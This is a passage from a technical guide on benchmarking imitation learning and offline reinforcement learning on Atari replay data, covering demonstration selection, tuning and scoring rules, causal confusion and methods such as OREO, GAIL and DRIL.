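None of the definitions so far requires an expert to be good by human standards. Omi and colleagues define the expert as whichever policy generated the dataset, and they set 100% at the dataset's average return. A bad player can therefore count as an expert, and an imitator can score 100% by playing equally badly.

Tatematsu and Wachi needed a definition for a different purpose. They worked with the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single network that other researchers had trained on the replay data of 41 games. The network chooses actions to reach a requested return, so its user has to know what return to request. Tatematsu and Wachi estimate how likely a return R is to be expert-level from the recordings:

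P(expert | R) ∝ (late episodes with return R) / (all episodes with return R)

Here "late" means the final 10%. If 60 of the 200 episodes with a return of 40 are late, the ratio is 0.3. In Time Pilot, the estimated ratio rises with the return, as expected. In Amidar, it is closer to a bell shape, which suggests that the highest-scoring episodes were not the most likely to be late. Selecting episodes by date and by score can therefore produce different experts from the same run. Tatematsu and Wachi acknowledge that "there is room for discussion" about their definition, and that some games may have no expert data.

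Their results also give a rough idea of how the recorded play compares with human play. Before their changes, the transformer had a human-normalised score of 849% in Breakout, 760% in Boxing and 11% in Seaquest. These scores are for a network trained on DQN's recordings, not for DQN itself, and a network that learns 41 games at once may play some of them worse than the agents it learned from. Even so, it would be surprising if the DQN agents were as expert at Seaquest as at Breakout.

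### A choice for Breakout and Seaquest

Suppose a tester wants to use both Breakout and Seaquest, a game about steering a submarine. It is better to fix the same slices for both games before training anything. Late play in Seaquest is probably weak, but the tester knows this only from the score, so using a late slice for Breakout and a different one for Seaquest would let the score influence the selection.

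For imitation and IRL, a reasonable choice is the last million steps of each run, leaving out the incomplete episode at the start. A fixed number of steps gives both games the same amount of data, which a fixed number of trajectories would not. To test whether a method can improve on its demonstrator, the tester could add a random 10% of whole trajectories, which was roughly enough in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments.

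| | Breakout | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Late trajectories in *Object-Aware Regularization* | 50 | 20 |
| Steps in these trajectories | 63,799 | 37,682 |
| Average steps per episode | 1,276 | 1,884 |
| Estimated episodes in the last million steps | 780 | 530 |
| Transformer's human-normalised score | 849% | 11% |

In Breakout, the tester can accurately call the late slice expert play. The agent was probably good enough for an IRL method to assume that it mostly did what its objective required, and a faithful copy of it should score well above the human reference.

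In Seaquest, "late-training DQN play" would be a more accurate label for the demonstrations. A policy that copies this play faithfully may reach only a small fraction of the human score and still succeed completely as imitation. The inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) result needs more caution, because a method that assumes near-optimal play may infer the wrong objective in Seaquest, as it might in Skiing.

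## Fixing the scoring and tuning rules before training

After choosing which slice of the data the learner will copy, the researcher must still choose a learning rate, a training length and a way to combine game scores into a single result. It is best to make these choices before training, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever options favour a preferred method.

Tuning is the most serious case. Suppose a researcher trains a program on Breakout recordings with 20 different learning rates, runs all 20 policies in the game and reports the best one. Each policy learned only from recordings, but choosing among them required playing the game, so the procedure is no longer offline. Doing the same in a hospital would mean trying 20 treatment policies on patients. In a test with a hidden score, choosing the policy this way also leaks the score, just as selecting demonstrations by score does.

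### Online and offline policy selection

Gulcehre and colleagues call this practice online policy selection. In offline policy selection, the researcher chooses among the trained policies using only recorded data. They see a use for both. Online selection shows what a learning algorithm could achieve with a perfect way to choose its settings, but it makes offline RL look more useful than it currently is and favours methods with more settings to adjust.

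Trying more settings can make a method look better by chance. Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each measured result. On average, the best result will overstate the method's true score by about 4 points with three settings and about 8 points with 12. In the Atari experiments of Gulcehre and colleagues, behavioural cloning had only a learning rate to tune, while BCQ also had a threshold with four candidate values.

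Offline selection usually relies on off-policy evaluation, which estimates from recorded steps what a policy would score in the game. The simplest estimate is the policy's own action values at the start of an episode, but if the network overestimates those values, the estimate will be too high as well. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) trained 210 policies with different networks and settings on each of the Atari games Enduro, Road Runner and Robotank. The offline estimates correlated with the true scores, but far from perfectly, and the paper proposes adding a limited amount of real play to improve the choice. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also tests selection methods on RL Unplugged's Atari data. Some of its experiments use candidate policies trained online, to check that a selection method does not depend on how the candidates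 were made.

These methods need the recorded rewards, so they can't be used in an imitation test that hides the score. Researchers can then only check how well each policy predicts actions in held-out recordings, which can be a poor guide to how well it plays. It is safer not to tune at all. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* used default settings from earlier work for all 27 games. The paper also reports that a stronger version of its method would have scored higher, but its main results keep the default.

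### Nine games for tuning, 37 for testing

As a compromise, RL Unplugged lets researchers tune by playing on nine of its 46 Atari games: Beam Rider, Demon Attack, Double Dunk, Ice Hockey, Ms. Pac-Man, Pooyan, Road Runner, Robotank and Zaxxon. For each method, they take the settings with the best median score over these nine games and apply them unchanged to the other 37.

To choose nine games that covered a range of difficulty, Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQN offline on every game and compared its play with the recordings. A game was hard if offline DQN scored below the average recorded play, medium if it scored between the average and the best recorded policy, and easy if it could beat the best. They ordered the games by difficulty and took every fifth one. (One sentence in their paper assigns these games to offline selection, but their list of games shows the opposite.) The ordering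 used scores from the 37 test games, but only to make the split representative.

Results on the nine games show how well a method can do with well-chosen settings. Results on the 37 also depend on whether those settings still work in other games without further adjustment. Offline DQN's median score dropped significantly between the two groups, which Gulcehre and colleagues take as a sign that the method is sensitive to its settings. REM and IQN, a relative of QR-DQN, did not show this drop.

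The rule has some weaknesses. The median of nine scores is the fifth-highest, so a setting can win even if it does very badly on four games. The 37 games are also only offline in a limited sense, because the researcher has already tested settings on nine others with the same console, controls and screen size. Gulcehre and colleagues call their approach naive and invite others to improve on it. They defend it as close to what people do in practice, which is to start from settings that worked on a similar problem. That defence is reasonable for a new Atari game but less convincing for a hospital that has no similar hospital to test settings on.

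### Which policy gets the score

A policy changes during training, so the rules must also specify which version's score to report. Agarwal and colleagues ran their agents in the game at regular intervals during training and reported the best evaluation score. A standard run had 200 evaluations of 125,000 steps each.

The best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. In Pong, an evaluation of 125,000 steps covers about 60 episodes. Suppose a policy averages 15 points, single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 4, and further training doesn't change how well it plays. Each evaluation has a standard error of about 0.5, and the best of 200 evaluations would be around 16.4.

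This bias is modest, and the DQN agent used for comparison benefits from the same rule. A more serious problem is that the rule hides instability. A program that plays well halfway through training and then collapses gets the same score as one that stays good, and someone without access to the game would not know when to stop training. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) says the field has no standard protocol and proposes reporting a running average of returns at the end of training instead.

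The length of training matters too. When Agarwal and colleagues gave each offline program as many updates as the original DQN agent, QR-DQN had a median score of 115.0% and REM 103.7%. With five times as many updates, REM led 123.8% to 118.9%. A researcher who chose the training length after seeing these results could make either method the winner. The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the network, made an even larger difference. Replacing the original optimiser with a newer one, Adam, raised offline DQN from 74.4% to 104.6% in the shorter runs.

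| | Settings | Policy scored | 100% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mostly published defaults | Best during training | DQN agent's best evaluation |
| Gulcehre and colleagues, 37 games | Carried over from nine games | After 2 million updates | DQN agent's best policy |
| *Object-Aware Regularization* | Same defaults for all games | Final | Human |

### What counts as 100%

The choice of scale can decide whether a policy appears to play better than a human. In Pong, *Object-Aware Regularization* reports an average of 3.2 points for ordinary behavioural cloning (BC) and 14.2 for OREO, its own variant, which hides objects at random during training so that the policy cannot rely on any single one. Random play scores about −20.7. Two human reference scores are in common use, 14.6 and 9.3. With the first, the human-normalised scores are

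BC: 100 × (3.2 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) ≈ 68%

OREO: 100 × (14.2 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) ≈ 99%

With the second set of references, the averages are 80% and 116%. The averages in *Object-Aware Regularization* match this set, which comes from the 2015 paper on DQN. So OREO is either just below human level or clearly above it, depending on which human player's scores are used as the reference.

A DQN-normalised score uses the agent that made the recordings as the reference instead of a human. The table assumes that this agent averages 19 points in Pong. The game ends when one side reaches 21, so no DQN score could produce lower percentages than those in the last row.

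| 100% mark in Pong | BC | OREO |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 14.6 points | 68% | 99% |
| Human, 9.3 points | 80% | 116% |
| DQN agent, 19 points (assumed) | 60% | 88% |
| Perfect play, 21 points | 57% | 84% |

Changing the scale never changes the order of two methods within one game, but it does change how much each game counts in an average. A game in which DQN is far better than the human reference counts much more on the human scale than on the DQN scale.

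For imitation, the DQN scale is usually more informative because it compares the copy with the original. Agarwal and colleagues describe their 100% mark as a fully trained DQN agent, but they score that agent, like all the others, by its best evaluation. That evaluation may come from an earlier, luckier moment, so a perfect copy of the last million steps would probably score a little below 100%. A better reference for a copy is the average return in the slice of data it learned from.

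The DQN scale also fails in Skiing and Solaris, where DQN did worse than random play. The usual formula would give a negative percentage to a policy that beats both. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by setting the worse of the two scores to 0% and the better to 100%, so in these games a perfect copy of DQN scores 0% and random play scores 100%.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

The next choice is how to combine scores across games. The mean uses every score but can depend heavily on a few very high ones. The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores, and ignores how high or low the others are. The interquartile mean is a compromise that discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

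*Object-Aware Regularization* gives detailed results for eight games. The percentages below are its scores rescaled with the 2015 references.

| Game | BC | OREO |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 235% | 314% |
| Pong | 80% | 116% |
| Enduro | 78% | 169% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 66% | 79% |
| Bank Heist | 59% | 67% |
| Up'n Down | 43% | 47% |
| Private Eye | 4% | 4% |
| Seaquest | 2% | 3% |
| **Mean** | 71% | 100% |
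| **Median** | 63% | 73% |
| **Interquartile mean** | 62% | 77% |

OREO scores highest on all three summaries, but its lead ranges from 10 points by the median to 16 by the interquartile mean and 29 by the mean. Its mean score is 100% of human level, but it reaches that level in only three of the eight games. Without Road Runner, the mean falls to 69%.

Which method ranks first can depend on whether scores are summarised by the mean or the median. The same paper tests two simpler ways of making a cloned policy less dependent on single details. Dropout switches off random units in the network during training, and DropBlock switches off blocks of neighbouring units. On 27 ordinary Atari games, DropBlock has the higher mean (99.0% against 91.5%), but Dropout has the higher median (53.3% against 47.7%).

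No single summary score suits every purpose. The median is a sensible default for describing performance on a typical game, but it would not change if a method failed completely on the games where it already scored below the median. Publishing the score for each game lets readers calculate whichever summary they need.

### Which games, and how many runs

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, examined how far the ranking of methods depends on the tasks that researchers happen to choose. One of their cases is RL Unplugged. They took the scores of seven methods on its 46 Atari games, ranked the methods separately on each game, and compared each ranking with the one based on the median over all the games. Their measure of agreement was the Kendall rank correlation,

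τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs),

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average was about 0.49. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so a single game typically puts about five of them in the opposite order to the overall ranking. Dehghani and colleagues also found that rankings by mean and by median disagree, and they point to Atlantis as a game where enormous scores dominate the mean.

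This result is a reason to be wary of papers that test only a few games. A ranking over 37 games may still be reliable, since much of the disagreement should average out, but a small selection can be very misleading. In Pong, Krull, Bank Heist, Kangaroo and Crazy Climber, the cloned policies of Gulcehre and colleagues outscored DQN, BCQ and REM, all trained on the same recordings. Anyone who tested only these five games would conclude that cloning works better than those three methods. But *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) compares eight methods on the 37 test games, and cloning has the lowest median, 50.8%. The other seven medians range from 83.1% to 109.1%.

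Chance also affects results within each game, and the usual remedy is to repeat the training. With n runs whose scores have a standard deviation of s, a 95% confidence interval for the average is

average ± t · s / √n,

where t is larger for small n. The margin is about 2.5 s with three runs, 1.2 s with five and 0.8 s with eight. In Pong, BC's 3.2 and OREO's 14.2 are averages over eight runs with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.4, so chance in training can hardly explain the difference. Alien is less clear. OREO scored 1,056 and Dropout 1,004, with standard deviations of 62 and 54. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 114, so the two may be equally good, although *Object-Aware Regularization* counts Alien among the 15 games where OREO came first. With three runs and the same spread, the interval would be about twice as wide.

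The spread across runs also depends on what changes between them. The five runs of Agarwal and colleagues each had a different demonstrator, so their spread includes differences between demonstrators. *Object-Aware Regularization* lists one set of demonstrations per game, which its eight runs seem to share. If so, its intervals show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training, but not if the demonstrator changed.

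Error bars need a similar check. Gulcehre and colleagues repeatedly drew a random sample of games, allowing repeats, and calculated the median each time. Their error bars cover the middle half of these medians. A 95% interval would be almost three times as wide if the medians follow a bell curve. The top five of the eight methods compared are within seven points of each other, so their order probably means little, but cloning trails them by much more.

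### A better player or a better copy

All these rules count a higher score as a better result. That is right for offline RL but not for imitation, because a perfect copy would have the same average score as its demonstrator. An imitator that reliably scores higher must be playing differently from the demonstrator.

As long as a copy scores below its demonstrator, score and fidelity usually improve together. If the DQN agent averages 19 points in Pong, OREO's 14.2 shows better play than BC's 3.2 and probably a closer copy. Above the demonstrator's score, a higher score no longer indicates a closer copy. On a scale where the demonstrator scores 100%, a copy at 120% is as far from the demonstrator's score as one at 80%.

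A copy can outscore its demonstrator quite easily. Gulcehre and colleagues had their cloned policies always take the action with the highest predicted probability, which removes the demonstrator's random moves and its switching between moves it rated about equally. This may well be the better way to play, but it differs from the recorded behaviour. The rules fixed before training should therefore also specify whether the copy samples its actions or always takes the most probable one.

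A copy that leaves out a DQN agent's random moves arguably fits the agent's objective better than one that includes them, since researchers know that objective and the random moves were never part of it. With a person, it is harder to tell a mistake from a preference, so a copy that takes a faster route through a game may have removed something the player wanted.

A test of imitation should therefore measure fidelity separately. There are several ways to do this:

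- **Agreement on held-out actions.** The researcher sets aside whole episodes and counts how often the copy picks the recorded action. Single frames won't do, because nearly identical neighbours would remain in the training data. Random moves keep even a perfect copy slightly below 100%.
- **Held-out loss.** The cloning loss on the same episodes also takes the copy's probabilities into account. Suppose the demonstrator goes RIGHT on 60% of visits to a screen and LEFT on 40%. A copy that always goes RIGHT agrees 60% of the time, while one that reproduces the 60/40 split agrees only 52% of the time. The loss correctly prefers the second copy.
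- **Matching state visits.** The researcher runs the copy in the game and checks whether it spends its time in the same situations as the demonstrator. If p(s) and q(s) are the shares of time that the two spend in situation s, one measure of the difference is ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|, which is 0 for identical visits and 1 for no overlap.
- **Matching results.** The researcher compares the full spread of scores and episode lengths, so that a copy with the right average but wildly uneven play does not pass.

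The first two use only recordings, so they judge the copy on screens that the demonstrator reached. The other two require the copy to play, so they can reveal whether it drifts into unfamiliar situations. State visits are the most direct test of behaviour but the hardest to measure on Atari, because almost every stack of images is unique. The researcher first has to group similar screens, for example by the positions of the ball and paddle in Pong. If the demonstrator's paddle spends 50%, 30% and 20% of the time in the top, middle and bottom thirds of the screen, and the copy's spends 30%, 30% and 40%, the difference is 0.2. The grouping affects this result, so the researcher should write it down before training too.

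## Running an imitation test

The run is short once the demonstrations are chosen and the scoring rules are written down. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the fullest imitation study on DQN Replay, cloning a policy from 50,000 steps took three hours on one graphics processor. Finding out why a cloned policy plays badly is harder, because a network can predict the recorded actions well and still do poorly in the game.

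### From recording to policy

Suppose the demonstrations are the last 20 Pong trajectories of a run, which total 41,402 steps. The images are already small and grey, so the main preparation is scaling the pixel values to between 0 and 1. The researcher also has to decide whether to cover the score digits and how many images to give the learner at once.

Giving the learner four images matches what the recorded agent saw, but the earlier images also reveal the agent's recent actions, and the learner may come to rely on those. The main experiments in the 2021 study use a single image to keep this problem separate from distractions within the current screen.

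A convolutional network, which looks for small visual patterns across the screen, turns the input into one number z(a) for each action. A softmax function then converts these numbers into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z(a)) / (the sum of exp(z(a′)) over all actions a′)

Training lowers the cloning loss −log π(a|s) on small batches of recorded steps. If the recorded action is RIGHT and the network gives it a probability of 0.6, the update pushes z(RIGHT) up with strength 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At a probability of 0.99 the push is 0.01, so training concentrates on steps where the network still gives the recorded action a low probability.

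Published recipes differ considerably. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) used cloning as a baseline on other Atari demonstrations, with the usual DQN network taking four images as input. The table compares its recipe with the single-image one.

| | Four-image recipe (2019) | Single-image recipe (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per game | 10 | 20 or 50 |
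| Score digits | Covered | Visible |
| Steps per batch | 32 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Stopping rule | Six checks in a row without a better held-out loss | 1,000 passes through the data |

The stopping rules matter most. The 2019 recipe sets aside 20% of the data and checks the loss on it after every 1,000 updates, but the 2021 recipe has no such check. In Pong, the 2021 recipe runs for about 40,000 updates and trains the network on every recorded choice 1,000 times, including the agent's random moves. That is probably long enough for the network to memorise many of those moves.

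The researcher then runs the finished policy in the game, with the same image processing and no further training. The 2021 study trained eight policies per game from different random seeds and averaged each policy's score over 100 episodes.

### How small errors compound

Cloning trains the copy on situations that the demonstrator reached. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, address the mismatch that follows once the copy plays for itself. In simplified form, Brantley and colleagues write the cloning objective as

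J(π) = the average of ℓ(π(s), π\*(s)) over the situations s that the demonstrator visits,

where π\* is the demonstrator's policy and ℓ measures the copy's error. The game score depends on the same average over the situations that the copy visits. A slightly late paddle produces a screen that is rare in the recordings, where the next error is more likely.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability e on any familiar screen, and an episode lasts T decisions. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, the expected number of wrong moves is e·T. If the first mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the episode, the number is roughly

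e·T²/2,

as long as e·T is small. The Pong demonstrations average about 2,070 decisions per episode. With one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the copy would make about 0.2 wrong moves per episode in the first case and about 200 in the second.

Most Atari games fall somewhere between these extremes. In Pong, a new serve after each lost point puts the copy back in a familiar position, while in Breakout it loses one of its five lives each time it misses the ball. *REGEN* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes the same accumulation of errors when one language model learns from another's answers.

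*expert in the loop*, a talk on imitation learning, describes a remedy called DAgger. The copy plays, sometimes with the demonstrator taking over, and the demonstrator labels each situation with the action it would have chosen. The researcher adds these labels to the data, retrains the copy and repeats. This supplies the examples that cloning lacks, from situations the copy reaches in its own play. But DQN Replay is a log of past choices and includes no agent to label new situations.

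### Causal confusion and the Pong scoreboard

Compounding errors make a second fault, causal confusion, more damaging. The 2021 study demonstrates causal confusion in Pong. The researchers trained some policies on ordinary screens and others on screens with the score covered, then tested all of them on both kinds of screen. Policies trained with the score visible did poorly when it was covered, and they were not good when it was visible either. Policies trained with it covered played well on both.

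The digits do not cause the agent's moves, but they probably help to predict them because the score identifies the rally. Within one game, a score of 12–3 lasts for a single rally, so 20 games contain at most 20 rallies with that score. A network can use the digits to look up what happened in those few rallies without learning to follow the ball, but this does not help in a new game, where the same score comes with a different rally.

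For the main experiments, the researchers added a stronger distractor, following a 2019 design by de Haan and colleagues. They drew the demonstrator's previous action on each image as a white number in the lower left corner. During testing, the number showed the copy's own previous action.

Suppose the demonstrator repeats its last move on 60% of steps. A copy that always repeats the previous move will be right 60% of the time, even on recordings it has never seen. But when it plays the game itself, it will repeat its first move until the game ends.

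This also explains why accuracy on held-out recordings is a poor guide to how well a policy plays. The researchers set aside five demonstrations of Pong with the distractor and tracked a cloned policy's accuracy on them during training. Accuracy did not follow the game score, so stopping at the most accurate version would not have produced the best player. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the same pattern of low prediction loss and poor play. They tested their remedy on two simple control tasks.

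A DQN agent is a convenient demonstrator for this test because its inputs are known. It never saw the white number, so the number cannot have influenced its choices. But a learner given a single image can use the number to infer something about recent movement, which the agent could see in its other three images. Some of the learner's reliance on the number may therefore be a sensible response to missing information.

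### How OREO hides objects

OREO, short for object-aware regularization, is the study's remedy for causal confusion. It works in two stages.

The first stage uses a network called a VQ-VAE to divide the screen into kinds of object. An encoder turns the image into a coarse grid of vectors, one for each region. The network replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 standard vectors, called codes, and a decoder learns to redraw the image from the codes alone. To redraw it well, the network has to give similar codes to regions that look alike. In the study's examples, the two paddles in Pong received the same or similar codes, as did the carrots in Gopher.

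The second stage is behavioural cloning with some of the codes switched off:

1. For each of the 512 codes, the program tosses a coin.
2. If the coin for a code comes up tails, the program sets the policy's features to zero in every region with that code.
3. It doubles the remaining features, so that their overall size stays about the same.
4. The policy predicts the recorded action from what is left, and the program updates it with the usual cloning loss.

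In symbols, the loss is

L = −log π(a | f(s) ⊙ M),

where f(s) is the grid of features, M is a grid of zeros and ones set by the coin tosses, and ⊙ means multiplying region by region. The program does this with five different masks for each image. When the policy plays the game, nothing is hidden.

If the score digits in Pong share one code, they are missing from about half of the masked images, and a policy that relied on them would often have to guess. Ordinary dropout is less effective at preventing this reliance because it switches off single units at random, which usually leaves some trace of the digits. But OREO cannot distinguish the irrelevant digits from the relevant ball, so it hides both equally often. The researchers acknowledge that it does not identify what causes the actions.

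The policy's encoder starts as a copy of the VQ-VAE's and continues to learn, which proved essential. On eight games, cloning with a fixed VQ-VAE encoder had a mean human-normalised score of 41.3%, against 70.8% for ordinary cloning and 100.1% for OREO. An encoder trained only to reconstruct the screen may lose small details that matter for choosing an action.

### What the scores show

The study compared OREO with ordinary cloning and six other methods on 27 games. Among those six, Cutout hides a random square of the image, and RandomShift moves the whole image by a few pixels. CCIL and CRLR are designed to identify which features cause the actions. All scores below are human-normalised.

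| Method | Median, distractor | Mean, distractor | Median, ordinary screens | Mean, ordinary screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 44.1% | 73.2% | 46.7% | 82.0% |
| Cutout | 42.0% | 69.5% | 42.9% | 75.0% |
| RandomShift | 47.6% | 88.1% | 47.3% | 91.7% |
| Dropout | 47.4% | 79.0% | 53.3% | 91.5% |
| DropBlock | 49.8% | 91.7% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| CCIL, without play | 36.2% | 71.7% | 36.8% | 85.4% |
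| CRLR | −1.5% | −45.9% | −1.5% | −45.4% |
| OREO | 51.2% | 105.6% | 53.6% | 114.9% |

OREO has the highest median and mean in both settings, but the size of its lead depends heavily on Boxing. The human reference score in that game is only 4.3 points and the random-play score is 0.1, so each point is worth about 24 percentage points. OREO's 36.4 points become 864%, and cloning's 18.8 become 445%. The next table shows the means recalculated with the same human references.

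| Scores with the distractor | Cloning | OREO | OREO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 27 games | 73% | 106% | 32 points |
| Mean without Boxing | 59% | 76% | 17 points |
| Mean without Boxing, Road Runner and Krull | 43% | 57% | 13 points |
| Median of all 27 games | 44% | 51% | 7 points |

Boxing alone accounts for almost half of OREO's lead in the mean. It also makes CRLR look worse than it was, accounting for 38 of the 46 points by which CRLR's mean falls below zero. OREO still does better than cloning in most games, and it reaches the human reference in ten of the 27, while cloning reaches it in six. But a typical improvement is much smaller than the 32-point difference in means suggests.

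The distractor lowered cloning's median by only about three points or less, and in eight games cloning scored higher with the white number than without it. OREO's lead over cloning is about the same in both settings. The researchers take this as evidence that OREO corrects confusion already present on ordinary screens. That may well explain part of the lead, given the scoreboard experiment. But they trained every policy for 1,000 passes without early stopping, and methods that hide part of the input also reduce ordinary memorisation. The average scores don't show how much each effect contributes.

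Giving cloning four images instead of one did not help either. In a smaller experiment with the distractor, on eight games with four runs each, cloning's mean was 62.3% with four images and 70.8% with one. It scored lower with four images in six of the eight games, even though it had the same views of the screen as the recorded agent. OREO's mean also fell, from 100.1% to 87.4%, though its median rose slightly. The extra images may have given the learner more ways to infer the previous action.

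The researchers tested OREO with 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 demonstrations per game, and it did better than cloning at every number. With only five, though, it did not beat the simpler Dropout and DropBlock, probably because the VQ-VAE needs more images to learn stable codes. OREO also failed in Demon Attack on ordinary screens, where it averaged 0 points and cloning averaged 239.

### Imitators that also play

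Some imitation methods let the learner practise in the game with the score hidden. They can address compounding errors directly, because the learner trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, but they are no longer offline.

The best known is GAIL, from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's play from the learner's. The learner receives a reward when the discriminator classifies its play as the demonstrator's, and training alternates between the two networks. In the original tests, GAIL matched the demonstrator on a simulated humanoid robot, while cloning reached at most 60% of the demonstrator's performance. The demonstrations came from trained control policies, and the tasks did not involve Atari images.

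DRIL, the method of Brantley and colleagues, uses disagreement as a warning sign. It trains several cloned policies on the same demonstrations. On familiar screens they should agree, and on unfamiliar ones they will probably differ. For a situation s and an action a, the learner pays a cost of

c(s, a) = the variance of π₁(a|s), π₂(a|s), … across the cloned policies.

If five policies all give RIGHT a probability of 0.9, the cost is 0. If their probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the cost is 0.1. Reinforcement learning then trains the learner to keep this cost low, which steers it back towards screens like those in the recordings. The cloning loss keeps its moves close to the demonstrator's. Unlike GAIL's reward, the cost function does not change as the learner improves. Brantley and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall is bounded by a term proportional to T times a coefficient,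 so it can avoid the T² growth of the worst case above.

The 2021 study ran GAIL and DRIL on six Atari games with the previous-action distractor, apparently with its usual DQN Replay demonstrations. Each method could play for 20 million steps, or about 15 days at normal speed. GAIL scored almost zero in most of the games. DRIL did better, but OREO beat it in most cases without playing. The researchers acknowledge that either method might overtake OREO with more practice.

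GAIL's failure on Atari images fits earlier reports. One possible reason is that the discriminator's task is too easy. If a beginner's Pong screens show scores such as 0–10 and the demonstrator's show 10–0, the discriminator can tell them apart by the score alone, and the resulting reward gives little guidance on how to move the paddle. DRIL can also suffer from causal confusion because it relies on cloned policies. When the researchers trained those policies with OREO, DRIL learned faster in Crazy Climber and Pong.

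These results are not directly comparable with DRIL's original ones. DRIL's published code generates demonstrations from pretrained agents in a public collection, and a bug made those agents play worse than their listed scores. The same caution applies to *SQIL*, which gives the learner a constant reward for matching the demonstrations. It reports better results than cloning on tasks that include Atari games, and results competitive with GAIL, which is not a strong baseline on Atari images. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) extends DRIL from joystick choices to continuous controls.

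### What has improved since 2021

Much of the later work uses recordings other than DQN Replay, so there is no simple series of scores on that dataset to compare. The later work has still changed how the 2021 results look.

One development concerns scale. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) trained cloned policies of many sizes on expert play from Atari games and from NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. With the best division of effort between network size and data, the loss followed

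L(C) = L₀ + k·C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation and L₀, k and α are constants fitted to the results. The game score improved predictably as well, and the best NetHack policy scored at least 1.7 times as much as earlier neural networks. So a lower cloning loss can go together with better play, at least in games with frequent rewards and without an added distractor.

Two things complicate applying this to DQN Replay. The random moves in the recordings set a minimum loss, as L₀ does in the formula. Also, a researcher can generate as much new play as they want from a fixed expert, but can enlarge a late-training slice only by adding earlier play, from when the agent was weaker. Still, the 2021 study used at most 170,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, so larger slices can be tested.

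Careful tuning has also helped. Omi and colleagues tried 200 settings of behavioural cloning on each of the Atari datasets they had recorded from PPO agents. The interquartile mean was 95% of the demonstrator's score, much better than cloning's old reputation would suggest. The learning rate mattered most, followed by dropout. The 95% figure is somewhat inflated because it averages only the best quarter of the settings in each game, chosen by running the trained agents in the game, and because the recordings lack sticky actions. Even so, cloning scored less than a quarter of the demonstrator's score in seven games, including Breakout and Demon Attack.

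Later work suggests that the previous-action distractor does less harm on recordings of trained agents than its popularity implies. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) drew the previous action on the screens of 20 Atari games, trained CQL, an offline RL method, and found causal confusion in only a few games. Enduro showed it most consistently, but in the 2021 study cloning did slightly better in Enduro with the distractor than without it. The effect seems to depend on the learning method as well as the game.

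The distractor's effect also depends on who is playing. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on recordings of people playing 15 games. The distractor lowered cloning's score in all 15, typically by about 26%, compared with about 9% on DQN Replay. People may hold a button down for longer, which would make their previous action a better predictor of the next. OREO's usual advantage over cloning with the distractor was also smaller, with a median of 7% compared with roughly 20% on DQN Replay.

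Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded where the players looked and added a second term to the cloning loss to penalise the network for responding to other parts of the screen. With the distractor, this improved on cloning by 27% on average, and by 33% when combined with a form of dropout that also uses gaze. This addresses the problem more directly than hiding objects at random, because it uses evidence about what mattered to the player. The method can't be used on DQN Replay in the same form, because a DQN agent has no gaze to record.

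*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) hides parts of the screen in 12 Atari games and finds that its causal version of DQN beats the ordinary versions. But its learner uses reinforcement learning and can request new data from a demonstrator, so the result provides little evidence about imitation from a fixed dataset.

### Diagnosing a poor copy

In Breakout, the 2021 study's cloned policies averaged 5.7 points with the distractor, or 13% of the human reference. OREO did worse, with 4.2. A weak demonstrator is unlikely to explain these low scores, because the transformer trained on DQN's recordings reached 849% in this game. The distractor is not the main cause either, because cloning scored only 6.4 points without it. The remaining explanations are the single-image input, which hides the ball's direction, and the small number of demonstrations. Compounding errors make both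 problems worse. Training again with four images, and then with a larger slice of the data, would help separate the two effects.

The table lists similar checks for other cases. Several causes can be present at once, so it is best to change one thing at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss stays high even with more data and a larger network | Inconsistent labels, because the agent changed during the slice or the input omits something it saw | Train on a narrower stretch of the run, then with four images, and see whether the loss falls |
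| Held-out accuracy is high, but the copy plays badly or keeps repeating one move | A distractor, such as the score or a trace of the previous action | Cover the suspected area, retrain, and test both policies on covered and uncovered screens |
| Training loss is close to zero, but held-out loss is rising | Too little data, so the network is memorising | Train on 5, 10, 20 and 50 episodes and see whether play is still improving at 50 |
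| The copy starts well and then falls apart | Compounding errors | Compare the situations that the copy and the demonstrator visit, early and late in an episode |
| The copy behaves like the demonstrator but scores far below a human | A weak demonstrator | After the test, compare the copy's score with the average return in the slice, clipping rewards in both or in neither |

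## Comparing imitation with methods that see the score

Behavioural cloning (BC) learns from the recorded actions alone, while offline RL also learns from the recorded rewards. If researchers train both on the same data and run both policies in the game, the gap

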